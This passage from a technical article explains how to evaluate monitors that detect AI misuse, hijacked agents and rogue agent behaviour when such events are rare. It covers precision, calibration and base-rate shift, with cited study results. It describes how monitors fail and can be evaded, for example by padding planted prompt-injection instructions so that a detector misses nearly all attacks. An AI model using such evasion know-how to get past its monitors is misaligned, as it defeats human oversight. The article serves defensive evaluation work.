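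| Monitor | AUROC | Partial area up to 10% | Recall | Innocent requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICP | 0.962 | 0.867 | 67.6% | 2.00% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.957 | 0.889 | 62.2% | 0.27% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.948 | 0.877 | 57.6% | 0.13% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.893 | 52.7% | 0.13% |

ICP had the highest AUROC of any monitor, but all three language models beat it at false-alarm rates below 10%. The gaps are small. Each partial area under the curve has a standard error of about 0.01, so the gap between ICP and Kimi K3 could easily be due to chance, though the gap between ICP and DeepSeek is less likely to be.

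Comparing recall in the table is also unfair, because ICP achieved its higher recall while flagging many more harmless requests. If one request in a thousand were harmful, about 3% of ICP's alerts would be correct, compared with 28% of DeepSeek's, though the DeepSeek figure is based on a single false alarm.

ICP outscored the language models on long agent sessions, the kind of data it was built for. Alfano and colleagues divided each session into short passages and labelled them separately. ICP's partial area for these passages was 0.884, and the language models scored between 0.756 and 0.781. ICP's weakness at low false-alarm rates on isolated requests therefore doesn't show that it is a worse monitor in general.

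Long sessions give a monitor more chances to raise a false alarm. Alfano and colleagues tested this on 3,217 innocent coding sessions, some as long as a million tokens. At a threshold meant to flag at most 5% of innocent sessions, ICP flagged 0.56%, or about 18. It still raised few false alarms in long sessions, and beyond 128,000 tokens it flagged a smaller share than two other probes. But 18 alerts across six session-length groups are too few to measure a trend precisely. The language models flagged even fewer sessions, but they judged whole sessions instead of scoring every token.

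A detector's false-alarm rate depends on the kind of innocent case. The same ICP threshold flagged 6.9% of innocent sessions from real deployments and 19% of those from a security testing firm, though the second figure has a standard error of nearly nine percentage points.

### False alarms by type of traffic

Google DeepMind measured these rates separately when it developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) divided innocent prompts into four types. Two were ordinary coding requests, either short or padded with code to around 900,000 tokens. The other two were prompts that resemble attacks, such as a question about how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. The table compares their selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to do the same job.

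| Innocent traffic | Flagged by probe | Flagged by Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Short coding requests | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Very long coding requests | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short cybersecurity questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Cybersecurity conversations | 11.5% | 19.7% |

A single false-alarm rate for the probe would depend almost entirely on the mix of prompt types in the test. It also wouldn't show that someone who asks security questions all day would trigger false alarms nearly ten times as often per prompt as an ordinary programmer.

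Kramár and colleagues combined the results by weighting false-alarm rates on ordinary traffic by 50, false-alarm rates on innocent security prompts by 2, and miss rates by 5. They reasoned that attacks are very rare, so a monitor should almost never flag ordinary requests, but that occasional false alarms on security questions are acceptable.

They set the threshold using only ordinary short prompts and short attacks, so one percentage point of false alarms counted as much as ten points of misses. If one prompt in a thousand were an attack, this weighting would make one missed attack as bad as about 100 false alarms, even though it sounds lenient towards misses. Under the Peirce score, one missed attack would be as bad as 999 false alarms.

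The weighted total can still hide how a detector fails. One simple probe missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts, while a variant of it missed only 2%. The first probe still had the better (lower) total, 6.2% against 8.6%, because the variant flagged 14% of ordinary very long prompts. Neither would be much use on long prompts, the first because it misses nearly all attacks and the variant because it raises too many false alarms, and only the separate error rates show this difference.

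### Areas estimated from few events

The choice of software can change AUPRC as much as the choice of detector. Drawing a straight line between two thresholds is correct on a ROC plot but not on a precision-recall plot. The invented monitor from earlier sections catches 800 of 1,000 hijackings with 9,990 false alarms. With no further information, the team would have to check the remaining sessions at random to catch the other 200. After finding 100 of them, it would have about 504,500 false alarms in total and a precision of 0.18%. A straight line from 7.4% precision at 800 hits to 0.1% at 1,000 would give a precision of 3.8% at 900, about 21 times too high.

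The error is largest for a detector that gives every case the same score. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) notes that the straight-line method then gives an AUPRC of (1 + π)/2 instead of π, the base rate. At a base rate of 0.1%, this useless detector would score 0.5005 when it should score 0.001.

Such mistakes occur in widely used programs. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values*, ran ten tools on the same classifier of immune cells and got six different values, from 0.416 to 0.684. In a contest to predict premature births, one of 13 teams ranked first by some calculations and last by others. Most of the tools agreed on AUROC. Chen and colleagues advise against drawing straight lines between tied scores and ask researchers to name the tool, its version and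 its method.

Ties are common when a language model does the scoring, because it often answers with a whole number. In the cyber-misuse study, Kimi K3 rated passages from 0 to 100. The 1% limit on false positives allowed 38 of the 3,846 innocent sessions to be flagged, but Kimi K3 flagged only 23, because lowering the threshold by one point would have exceeded the limit.

Even when calculated correctly, average precision is unstable with few events. With only one event, it equals 1 divided by that event's rank, so dropping from first place to second halves the score. If the only hijacking in a million sessions is ranked 100th, the average precision is 0.01 and the AUROC is 0.9999. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) notes that uncertainty in the hit rate and false-alarm rate carries over into precision, so a curve that looks precise may be based on very little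 data.

Researchers often estimate a score's uncertainty with a bootstrap. They draw a new sample of the same size from their cases, with repeats allowed, recalculate the score, and do this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results gives an interval. If the original sample has three events, about 5% of the new samples contain none, and AUROC is then undefined. If all three events rank at the top, every new sample that contains an event has a perfect score, so the interval has zero width.

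*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) tested 95% intervals for F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, at a base rate of 10%. With 30 to 100 cases, and so about three to ten events, the intervals rarely contained the true value even 90% of the time. Adding small artificial counts to each sample raised this to almost exactly 95%. At a base rate of 0.1%, getting three to ten events would take 3,000 to 10,000 cases.

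Resampling must also keep related cases together. Alfano and colleagues had 116,589 labelled passages, but many came from the same or related conversations, so they resampled 3,619 groups of conversations. Treating every passage as independent would probably have made their intervals too narrow. They also warn against trusting a standard error of zero. GLM-5.3 Flash flagged none of the 3,217 innocent coding sessions, so every bootstrap resample also has a false-alarm rate of zero, but a 95% interval designed for proportions extends to 0.12%.

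## What happens when the base rate or the mix of cases changes

Developers rarely test a detector under the conditions in which it will be used. In use, attacks may be a thousand times rarer than in the test set, and the innocent cases may look more suspicious. A simple formula gives the new precision if only the base rate changes, but it can be badly wrong if the cases change too.

### One monitor at three base rates

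The hypothetical monitor flags 80% of hijacked sessions and 1% of the rest. The table shows its results for a million sessions at three base rates.

| | π = 2% | π = 0.1% | π = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked sessions | 20,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Hits | 16,000 | 800 | 8 |
| False alarms | 9,800 | 9,990 | 10,000 |
| Precision | 62% | 7.4% | 0.08% |
| F1 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.002 |
| Hit rate H | 80% | 80% | 80% |
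| False-alarm rate F | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| EDI | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The pattern is easier to see in odds, meaning the chance of an event divided by the chance of no event:

odds that an alert is real = π/(1 − π) × H/F.

H/F is 80 here, so an alert multiplies the odds of a hijacking by 80 at every base rate. At a base rate of 2%, most alerts are real. At 0.001%, an alert raises the chance of a hijacking from one in 100,000 to only about one in 1,250. For half the alerts to be real at that base rate, the monitor would have to cut its false-alarm rate to 0.0008%, or eight false alarms in a million sessions.

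If hijackings fall from 0.1% to 0.001% of sessions, a security team might not notice this from its workload, because the number of alerts drops only from 10,790 to about 10,008.

The measures in the last four rows are good for judging the detector. If H falls from one month to the next, the monitor has got worse at catching hijackings, whereas a fall in precision may only mean that attackers have been less active. Precision is good for deciding how many people to hire and how seriously to take an alert. The number of missed hijackings also depends on the base rate, falling from 4,000 to 2 across the table. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), which tests detectors of planted instructions, similarly separates measures that do not depend on the base rate from "deployed risk", which should depend on it. One of its measures, a Brier score calculated only on attacks, does not depend on the base rate, but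 like any score that covers only the disasters, it means little without the false-alarm rate.

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, had an unusual chance to check the formula against real data. They used a detector that scans the price of American stock futures for sudden jumps, in order to find official economic announcements. Because the announcement dates are public, they could tell which detections were real. They ran it on three sets of dates:

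| Dates searched | Share with an announcement | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve meetings | 100% | 100% |
| First Fridays of the month | 82% | 91% |
| Business days 6 to 16 of the month | 10.5% | 18.3% |

The formula gives a precision of 17.7% for the third set, close to the actual figure, whereas averaging the first two results gives 95.5%. The 17.7% was not a pure prediction, because Huang and colleagues used the detector's hit rate on the third set, about two-thirds. Using its 90% hit rate on the Federal Reserve dates would have given 23%, still far better than 95.5%. But those dates alone could not supply a false-alarm rate, because every one of them had an announcement. For the same reason, a test set made almost entirely of attacks gives very little information about how a detector will behave when attacks are rare.

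### Updating stated probabilities

A forecaster who keeps saying 0.1% after the base rate has risen to 1% underestimates the risk by a factor of ten, but this error barely changes the Brier score. The excess loss is (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000081, while always forecasting 1% scores 0.0099. The forecaster's Brier skill relative to that 1% forecast is therefore −0.8%. The logarithmic skill against the same baseline is −25%.

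Both scores penalize a forecaster more for failing to notice that the world has become safer than for failing to notice that it has become more dangerous. If the base rate falls from 1% to 0.1% and the forecaster keeps saying 1%, the Brier skill is −8% and the logarithmic skill is −85%.

If only the base rate has changed, there is an exact way to update a stated probability. The evidence in a particular case multiplies the odds by the same amount as before, so only the starting odds need replacing:

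new odds = old odds × [π₁/(1 − π₁)] / [π₀/(1 − π₀)],

where π₀ is the old base rate and π₁ the new one. When the rate rises from 0.1% to 1%, every forecast's odds increase by a factor of 10.09. The invented monitor's probability for a session with an alert rises from 7.4% to 45%, and its probability for one without an alert rises from 0.02% to 0.2%. With more than two outcomes, such as several kinds of misuse, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) multiplies each probability by the ratio of its new base rate to its old one, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

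| Forecasts after the base rate rises to 1% | Brier skill | Logarithmic skill |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% for every session | −0.8% | −25% |
| The monitor's old probabilities | 10% | 31% |
| The monitor's updated probabilities | 35% | 52% |

The monitor's outdated forecasts noticeably worsen its Brier score, because 7.4% is far from 45%. The score is insensitive to changes in the base rate mainly when every forecast stays close to zero.

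A developer who trains a detector on equal numbers of attacks and innocent sessions needs to make the same correction. If the detector gives a session a 90% chance of being an attack, the corrected probability is 0.9% where the base rate is 0.1%.

Updating a forecast does not correct an error that was already in it. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* points out that the error in the log odds stays the same size, though the error in the probability may grow or shrink. The overconfident version of the monitor gave alerts a 15% chance when the true figure was 7.4%. After the update, it gives them 64% when the true figure is 45%. The odds are too high by a factor of 2.2 both times, but the error in the probability has grown from 8 percentage points to 19.

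### Average precision at a chosen base rate

AUPRC changes with the base rate because precision does. Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, recalculate precision as if the test set had a chosen base rate π₀ instead of its actual one, π:

calibrated precision = hits / (hits + k × false alarms), where k = π(1 − π₀) / (π₀(1 − π)).

If half of the test cases are attacks and the chosen rate is 2%, k is 49, so each false alarm in the test represents 49 in actual use. Calibrated average precision multiplies the false alarms by k when calculating precision, then averages that precision over the hits.

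In the earlier example of ten sessions, the three hijacked ones ranked 1st, 3rd and 7th, for an average precision of 0.70. At a base rate of 2%, k is 21, and the precision at the three hits becomes 100%, 2/(2 + 21) = 8.7% and 3/(3 + 84) = 3.4%, which average 0.37. At 0.1% the average is 0.34. The calibrated average can't fall below one third, however rare hijackings become, because one hijacked session outranked all seven innocent ones. A thousand innocent sessions would probably include some that outranked it, but calibration only reweights the false alarms that were already in the test.

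A developer could instead discard attacks at random until the test set has the right proportion. Siblini and colleagues did the equivalent 1,000 times on credit card data, and the average result was almost the same as the one from their formula. The formula is better because it uses every attack. When Abbasi and colleagues switched to the formula in their study of hijacked agents, one of their intervals became less than half as wide.

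The choice of π₀ can also change which detector ranks first. Siblini and colleagues tested precision measures calibrated to a 50% base rate on four data sets where fewer than 1% of cases were events. The resulting model rankings were closer to AUROC's than to those from the uncalibrated measures. They recommend a π₀ close to the real rate unless there is a reason to choose another. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) applies the same correction to F1.

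### Hijacked agents at a 2% attack rate

In October 2026, Abbasi and colleagues used these methods to find out what ordinary evaluations miss. The eleven evaluations they audited had a high share of attacks or anomalies in their test sets (16% to 86%). Only four reported any measure that doesn't depend on a threshold, six had no test on a second benchmark or source, and only one included attackers who adapt to the detector. They found the evaluations through targeted searches, so they may have missed some.

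They then tested their own detectors on AgentDrift, a set of synthetic agent sessions. The test data had 831 sessions with attacks and 825 without. They set each detector's threshold using only the training data, so that it caught 80% of the attacks there. The table includes AlignmentCheck, the monitor described earlier that uses a language model to judge whether each step serves the user's purpose. In this test, the language model was Llama 3.3 70B, an open model.

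| What the detector reads | AUROC | Calibrated average precision at 2% | H | F | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, such as session length | 0.830 | 0.152 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 5.4% |
| Behaviour and counts of tools | 0.879 | 0.232 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Behaviour and order of tools | 0.936 | 0.382 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% |
| Full text | 0.999 | 0.984 | 76.3% | 0% | 100% |
| AlignmentCheck | 0.856 | 0.089 | 76.9% | 17.3% | 8.3% |

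That detector has an AUROC of 0.879 but an H/F of only 4, compared with 80 for the invented monitor. About 80% of its alerts on the test set were real. At a 2% attack rate, it would produce 12.2 false alarms for every hit, and at a 0.1% attack rate, only 0.4% of its alerts would be real.

The ranking of the detectors also depends on the measure. AlignmentCheck has a higher AUROC than the behaviour-only detector and a higher precision at its threshold, but a much lower calibrated average precision. Average precision depends heavily on the top of the ranking, where AlignmentCheck apparently placed more innocent sessions. A team that can check only the few most suspicious sessions might prefer the behaviour-only detector, though that detector does worse at the thresholds in the table.

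The text detector had perfect precision because it raised no false alarms in 825 innocent sessions. Its actual false-alarm rate could still be slightly above 0.4%, which would give a precision of about 77% at a 2% attack rate and 14% at 0.1%. The detector had also learned to recognize templates rather than attacks. AgentDrift's generator used different templates for different kinds of session, so the token "2026" appeared in 74% of ordinary innocent sessions and 5% of attacked ones.

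### Which innocent cases are in the test

As with the cyberattack probes described earlier, the false-alarm rates of these detectors depended on the kind of innocent case. AgentDrift has ordinary innocent sessions and "hard negatives", which are innocent sessions that resemble attacks. The detector with an AUROC of 0.879 flagged 11.8% of the ordinary ones and 38.7% of the hard ones. With hard negatives as 27% of the innocent sessions, as in the test, F is

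0.73 × 11.8% + 0.27 × 38.7% = 19%.

At a 2% attack rate, the detector's precision is 0.117 if all the innocent sessions are ordinary, 0.076 with the test's mix of ordinary sessions and hard negatives, and 0.039 if they are all hard negatives. Replacing all the ordinary sessions with hard negatives lowers precision as much as cutting the attack rate from 2% to about 0.6% would.

Testing a detector on easier innocent cases can make it look three times as precise without improving it. Hard negatives are useful for finding a detector's weaknesses, but a test made only of hard negatives will exaggerate how often ordinary users cause false alarms. The fairest figure weights the false-alarm rate for each kind of innocent case by how common that kind is in real use. An AI company can estimate these frequencies from its own traffic, even if it has never seen a successful attack.

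### When the hit rate and false-alarm rate move too

The precision formula, the odds correction and calibrated average precision all assume that only the proportions of attacks and innocent cases change, while each class looks the same as before. *Shift Happens* (2021) calls this kind of change prior probability shift. Abbasi and colleagues' other experiments show that this assumption easily fails.

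New tools alone can break a detector. One sequence detector treated every unfamiliar tool as the same "unknown" tool, but its training data contained no unknown tools. Hiding all the tool names at test time raised its false-alarm rate from 4.5% to 73.7% and lowered its AUROC from 0.936 to 0.674. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would then be at most 2.7%, down from 23.8%, even if it caught every attack. A detector that read only behaviour was unaffected and now outperformed both detectors that used tool names. Replacing a fifth of the tool names with "unknown" during training largely fixed the false alarms, keeping their rate between 5% and 7%.

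Performance fell further when the detectors were tested on a new benchmark. On AgentDojo, which has recordings of real models working as agents, every detector trained on AgentDrift had an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.52, about the same as guessing. The text detector reached 0.996 when trained on AgentDojo, so the attacks there could be detected. AlignmentCheck, which needed no training on either benchmark, had an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo. But with its built-in decision rule, it flagged 90% of hijacked sessions and 17.3% of innocent ones, for a precision of 9.6% at a 2% attack rate. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the underlying model, it flagged only 3.8% of innocent sessions on AgentDojo but 31.3% on AgentDrift, so its precision at the same attack rate was 32% on AgentDojo and 5.4% on AgentDrift.

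Attackers can also adapt. Several of the detectors had learned to rely on tools returning shorter text in attacked sessions, and the attacker writes part of that text. When 1,200 characters were added to each planted instruction, the hit rate of the detector with an AUROC of 0.879 fell from 77.1% to 3.3%. Its false-alarm rate would stay at 19.2%, so at a 2% attack rate only 0.35% of its alerts would be real, and a session with an alert would be less likely to have been attacked than an average one. Abbasi and colleagues didn't test whether the longer instructions would still fool the agents.

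Even without adaptation, whatever raises the base rate may also change the mix of innocent cases, which here include failed attacks. Suppose nine attacks fail for every one that succeeds. The same detector flagged 21.8% of failed attacks, nearly twice its rate for ordinary innocent sessions. If successful hijackings rise from 0.2% of sessions to 5% because attackers try 25 times as often, failed attacks rise from 1.8% to 45%. The false-alarm rate then rises from 12.0% to 16.5%, and precision is 20%. Using the old false-alarm rate, the formula would have predicted 25%.

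Leeflang, Reitsma and colleagues (2013), in *Variation of a test's sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, found that the hit rate or the false-alarm rate changed significantly with prevalence in 8 of 23 meta-analyses of medical tests. The false-alarm rate tended to be higher where the disease was more common. In a larger sample of diagnostic studies, Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that both rates tended to be higher in such places. One reason may be that a place with more sick people also has more people who are nearly sick. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* models a disease as a trait above some threshold and makes it rarer by lowering the population's average. In the model, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate both fall as the disease becomes rarer, and H/F rises by as much as a factor of ten.

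If AI failures followed that pattern, a monitor's precision would fall more slowly than the formula predicts as failures became rarer. This is unsafe to rely on, because attackers who know about the monitor would lower its hit rate without lowering its false-alarm rate, and the medical studies don't cover such attackers.

Sometimes the base rate changes but the stated probabilities should not. In the earlier example of two kinds of agent, attackers hijacked 5% of sessions with agents that read email and 0.1% of the others. If email agents grow from 50% of sessions to 80%, the overall base rate rises from 2.55% to 4.02%, but forecasts of 5% and 0.1% are still correct. The odds correction would wrongly raise the 5% to 7.8%. The false-alarm rate of a detector that flags every email agent would rise from 49% to 79%, even though neither kind of agent had changed. *Shift Happens* calls this covariate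 shift. Before correcting a forecast, a developer therefore has to find out whether each kind of case has become riskier or the risky kinds have become more common.

Abbasi and colleagues turn their findings into a checklist for evaluating detectors of hijacked agents:

1. Report AUROC together with calibrated average precision and precision at a fixed threshold, for stated attack rates such as 1% to 10%.
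2. Describe the innocent cases, and give the false-alarm rate for each kind and the hit rate for each kind of attack.
3. State how many of the tool calls in the test use tools from the training data, and include a test where many tools are new.
4. Choose thresholds without using the test data, check how they hold up on each test set, and hide some tool names during training if new tools are likely.
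5. Include a simple text detector to expose benchmarks that give the answer away, and alter any clue that an attacker controls.
6. When a detector fails on a new benchmark, train the same kind of detector on that benchmark to see whether the task is possible there, and say how failed attacks are labelled.
7. Hold ready-made monitors to the same standard, including their built-in decision rules.

The suggested range of 1% to 10% should go lower for catastrophic failures. Abbasi and colleagues based its lower end on the size of their test set, not on evidence that real attacks are that common.

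### Precision at assumed base rates in other 2026 studies

Several other groups report precision at a base rate they consider realistic. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tests tools that look for invented citations in scientific papers, assuming that 2% of citations are invented. *StepShield* (2026) compares detectors of rogue AI agents at the 8.1% rate in its test set. *SITO* (Tuzhykov, 2026) evaluates a commercial service that screens messages for fraud and abuse, at rates of 1%, 5% and 10%.

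The last column of the table applies the precision formula to their results at a base rate of 0.1%.

| Detector | H | F | Assumed base rate | Precision | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, citations (Kim and colleagues) | 47.6% | 5.0% | 2% | 16% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, citations (Kim and colleagues) | 91.1% | 70.2% | 2% | 2.6% | 0.1% |
| LLMJudge, rogue agents (*StepShield*) | 95.4% | 5.6% | 8.1% | 60% | 1.7% |
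| StaticGuard, rogue agents (*StepShield*) | 86% | 78% | 8.1% | 8.9% | 0.1% |
| Payment fraud, worst case (Tuzhykov) | 77.4% | 3.2% | 1% | 19.5% | 2.4% |

*StepShield* describes 8.1% as a realistic base rate and concludes that LLMJudge's low false-alarm rate makes it useful in practice. That may be true for minor misbehaviour. If a failure occurred in one session in a thousand, more than 98% of LLMJudge's alerts would be false.

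Kim and colleagues point out that the base rate cancels when they compare the precision of two tools, so the tool with the higher H/F has the higher precision at any base rate. It isn't necessarily the better tool, though. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest precision of the independent tools but missed more than half of the invented citations. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 90.6% of them, with a 15.4% false-alarm rate and 11% precision. A conference that prioritized catching fabrications might well accept the extra false alarms.

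False-alarm rates also changed in their results. GPT-5.1's rate rose from 41% to 76% on papers published after most of the models' training data ended, because it tended to flag whatever it didn't recognise. Rewording the prompt changed a model's false-alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points but barely changed the models' ranking. A precision calculated from one prompt and one year's papers could therefore be far off, even with the right base rate.

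*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether language models can predict from an agent's early steps that it will later act unethically. It assumes a base rate of 8%, the share of user requests that are malicious, which it describes as only the closest available stand-in for how often models misbehave. GPT-5.4 had a precision of 100% but missed 31% of the unethical cases. No model achieved both a miss rate of 25% or less and a precision of at least 70%.

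The false-alarm rate alone can rule out high precision. If the base rate is π and the false-alarm rate is F, precision is at most π / (π + (1 − π)F), even for a detector that catches every failure. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, set their monitor of failed agent tasks to flag up to 10% of successful runs. If 1% of runs failed and the monitor flagged the full 10% of successful ones, its precision could not exceed about 9%. They recommend using such a monitor to decide which runs people should review first. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, also propose reporting precision at stated base rates for defences against fake video calls, but they have not yet tested their proposal.

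### When nobody knows the base rate

Any single base rate assumed for catastrophic failures is close to a guess, so a developer can report precision over a range of base rates. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) does this for a detector of attacks on an agent's stored memories, with attack rates from 0.01% to 10%. The detector caught 98% of attacks but flagged at least 24.7% of harmless sessions. At that false-alarm rate, its precision rises from 0.04% at the lowest attack rate to 31% at the highest, so it would be a poor basis for blocking sessions automatically at any of these rates.

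The hit rate (H) and false-alarm rate (F) are uncertain too. Tuzhykov found no false alarms in the English test of payment fraud, which had fewer than 120 harmless messages. A false-alarm rate of zero would imply a precision of 100% at every base rate. He therefore used the lower end of the 95% interval for the hit rate and the upper end for the false-alarm rate, and got a precision of at least 19.5% at a base rate of 1%. This bound is cautious because it assumes that both rates are at their worst at once.

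The next table does the same for the invented monitor, in both directions, assuming the developer tested it on 200 hijacked sessions and 10,000 innocent ones. Those sample sizes give 95% intervals of about 74% to 85% for H and 0.82% to 1.22% for F.

| Base rate | Lowest precision | Best estimate | Highest precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 5.7% | 7.4% | 9.4% |
| 1% | 38% | 45% | 51% |

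The base rate matters far more than sampling error here, so a larger test would barely narrow the overall range. If the false-alarm rate varies much between different mixes of innocent cases, the developer should add rows for them. If the result has to be a single number, Siblini and colleagues suggest using the lowest base rate the developer expects. This gives the worst case for precision but not for harm, because more hijackings get past the monitor when the base rate is high.

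To state the chance that a single alert is real, a developer should average the possible base rates before applying the formula. If 0.01% and 1% are equally likely, the average is 0.505%, and the chance is 29%. Averaging the two precisions gives only 23% because it leaves out that an alert is itself evidence for the higher rate.

It can also help to turn the question around and ask how common hijackings would have to be for the alerts to be worth checking. For a required precision p, the formula gives

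π/(1 − π) = p/(1 − p) × F/H.

If a team is willing to check ten alerts to find one hijacking, the invented monitor is good enough when at least one session in about 720 is hijacked. If the team wants half of its alerts to be real, at least one session in 81 must be hijacked. People who disagree about the true rate can still agree on these thresholds, and then argue only about whether the true rate is above or below them.

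A developer can learn little about the base rate from the number of alerts alone. In theory, the share of sessions with an alert is F + π(H − F), which the developer can solve for π. At a base rate of 0.1%, the invented monitor flags 1.079% of sessions. If the developer assumes that F is exactly 1%, the estimate of π is correct. With an F of 0.9%, the estimate is 0.23%, more than double the true rate, and with an F of 1.1%, it is negative. The interval from the test of 10,000 innocent sessions includes all three values of F. Checking a random sample of the alerts works much better, because it measures precision directly under current conditions and requires no assumptions about the base rate or the mix of cases, but it can't detect hijackings that the monitor missed.

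## Scoring against measured rates instead of single outcomes

If a developer can run the same situation many times, the share of runs in which an event occurs measures its true probability q. An evaluator can then calculate a forecast's excess loss directly, without waiting for real events to occur. This works for simulated cities and for language models, which can give a different reply each time they get the same prompt, but not for epidemics, which can't be rerun.

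### What replays add

Scoring a forecast against the rate measured in 1,000 runs is the same as scoring it against each of the 1,000 outcomes, averaging the scores, and subtracting an amount that is equal for every forecaster. Replays therefore provide no more information per outcome, but they make outcomes easier to collect.

Earlier sections compared forecasts of 0.01% and 0.3% for an event with a true probability of 0.1%. Their expected logarithmic scores differ by 0.0005 nats, while a single event shifts the comparison by 3.4 nats. The expected difference reaches twice its standard error after about 180,000 outcomes. We will not observe that many real outcomes for a catastrophe, but a simulator can generate them. In the city simulator that Lee and colleagues used, ten game years take about 0.11 seconds to run, so one processor core could produce that many outcomes in five and a half hours.

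Replays also show how well a perfect forecaster would have done, which a single outcome cannot. But the measured rate has sampling error. After 1,000 runs, the standard error for an event with a 1.5% chance is about 0.4 percentage points, and an event that never occurred could still have a 0.3% chance.

### Rare disasters in a simulated city

Lee and colleagues tested 24 language models on Micropolis, the open-source release of the original SimCity. They ran 15 of the game's cities without a mayor, paused each at game years 20 and 30, and ran the game forward from each of these 30 snapshots 1,000 times with different random numbers. The models read a text report on the city and answered 25 yes/no questions for each of four horizons, from three to ten game years ahead. The questions included whether a nuclear meltdown would occur and whether two or more earthquakes would strike.

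Of the 3,000 questions, 940 had a measured rate above zero and no higher than 5%. Lee and colleagues called these the tail questions and fixed the set before any model made a forecast. Because they selected the questions by measured rate and not by outcome, predicting disaster every time scores badly. They scored the tail questions in excess bits, the excess logarithmic loss in base 2. A forecast of 99.9% for an event with a 1.5% chance has an excess of about 9.7 bits.

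All 24 models overestimated the probability of the tail events, though more capable models did so by less. The measured rates averaged 1.5%, while the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. The best model, GPT-5.5, had an excess of 0.048 bits, and the worst, Qwen3.5-Flash, had an excess of 0.599 bits.

Lee and colleagues compared the models with two simple forecasts. The first was the base rate, the average measured rate for the same question and horizon in the other 14 cities. It had an excess of 0.124 bits, and 16 models beat it. The second was a constant 5%, which had an excess of 0.035 bits and beat every model.

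### Why the constant has an unfair advantage

The constant forecast of 5% relies on information that the models weren't given. Lee and colleagues built the tail set only from questions with a measured rate of at most 5%. The models received 50 questions at a time, with rare and common events mixed together and nothing to indicate which were which. Forecasting 5% on all 3,000 questions would have been too low on 1,234 of them, often by a wide margin.

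Knowing the question set helps more than knowing the cities. When Lee and colleagues recalculated the base rates using only tail questions, the excess fell from 0.124 to 0.005 bits, far below any model's.

The same selection makes sensible forecasters look biased. Suppose two cities have identical reports, but the true chance of a meltdown is 1% in one and 9% in the other. The best forecast for both is 5%. Only the first city's question enters the tail set, where 5% looks like a fivefold overestimate. This happens here because the replays start from the full state of the simulator, while the models received only a summary of it. Even a forecaster who used the report perfectly would therefore show some of the overestimation.

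Leaving out the 826 questions with a measured rate of zero has a similar effect. An event with a true chance of one in 10,000 has a 9.5% chance of occurring at least once in 1,000 replays. If it occurs, it enters the tail set with a measured rate at least ten times too high, and otherwise the evaluator drops the question. The scoring also raised any forecast below 0.1% to 0.1%, so forecasts of one in a thousand and one in a million receive the same score.

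The models may also have had little incentive to estimate small probabilities accurately. The prompt stated that the Brier score would decide the result, and under that score the difference between 1% and 5% hardly matters. Lee and colleagues did not test whether naming the logarithmic score would change the answers, but they found that the size of the overestimation depends on how they asked.

### A different result in a strategy game

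Lee and colleagues repeated the test on FreeCiv, a strategy game in which five computer-controlled civilizations compete. They paused eight games at turn 60 and replayed each one 1,000 times to turn 210.

| | City simulator | Strategy game |
|---|---|---|
| Tail questions | 940 | 300 |
| Average measured rate | 1.5% | 2% |
| Models' average forecasts | 5% to 30% | 13% to 34% |
| Excess, average of 24 models | 0.14 bits | 0.33 bits |
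| Excess, base rate | 0.124 bits | 0.268 bits |
| Models that beat the base rate | 16 | 9 |
| Excess, constant 5% | 0.035 bits | 0.030 bits |
| Models that beat the constant | 0 | 0 |

In the strategy game, the nine models that beat the base rate were the ones that gave the lowest forecasts across all questions. Low forecasts improved their scores on rare events but worsened them on common ones. Claude Sonnet 5 ranked first of 24 models on the tail questions and 22nd on questions with rates between 5% and 95%. GPT-5 Nano ranked second and 23rd.

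The models barely distinguished rare events from common ones in this game. Their forecasts averaged 21% for events with a 2% chance and 31% for events with a 50% chance. The base rate averaged 17% on the same tail questions, even though it was calculated from the measured rates in the other seven games. Much of the apparent overestimation therefore seems to come from how the questions were selected, and the models' inability to identify the rare events is the more serious fault. A tail score alone would not have shown this, so an evaluator should always report the score on common events next to it.

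*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) used an earlier version of the benchmark, with one continuation of each game instead of 1,000. It found that more capable models made worse long-range forecasts of quantities such as territory (a rank correlation of −0.42 between capability and accuracy) but did better on yes/no questions about the same games (+0.45). The more capable models had raised their upper estimates to follow growth that later collapsed, and questions with a single threshold hid the resulting error. In the later version, more capable models did better on quantities too (+0.59). The models and questions had also changed, so the additional continuations may not be the reason for the reversal.

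### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

A developer can send a language model the same prompt thousands of times and measure how often it fails. But users will send billions of different prompts, and the test set may not include the most dangerous ones.

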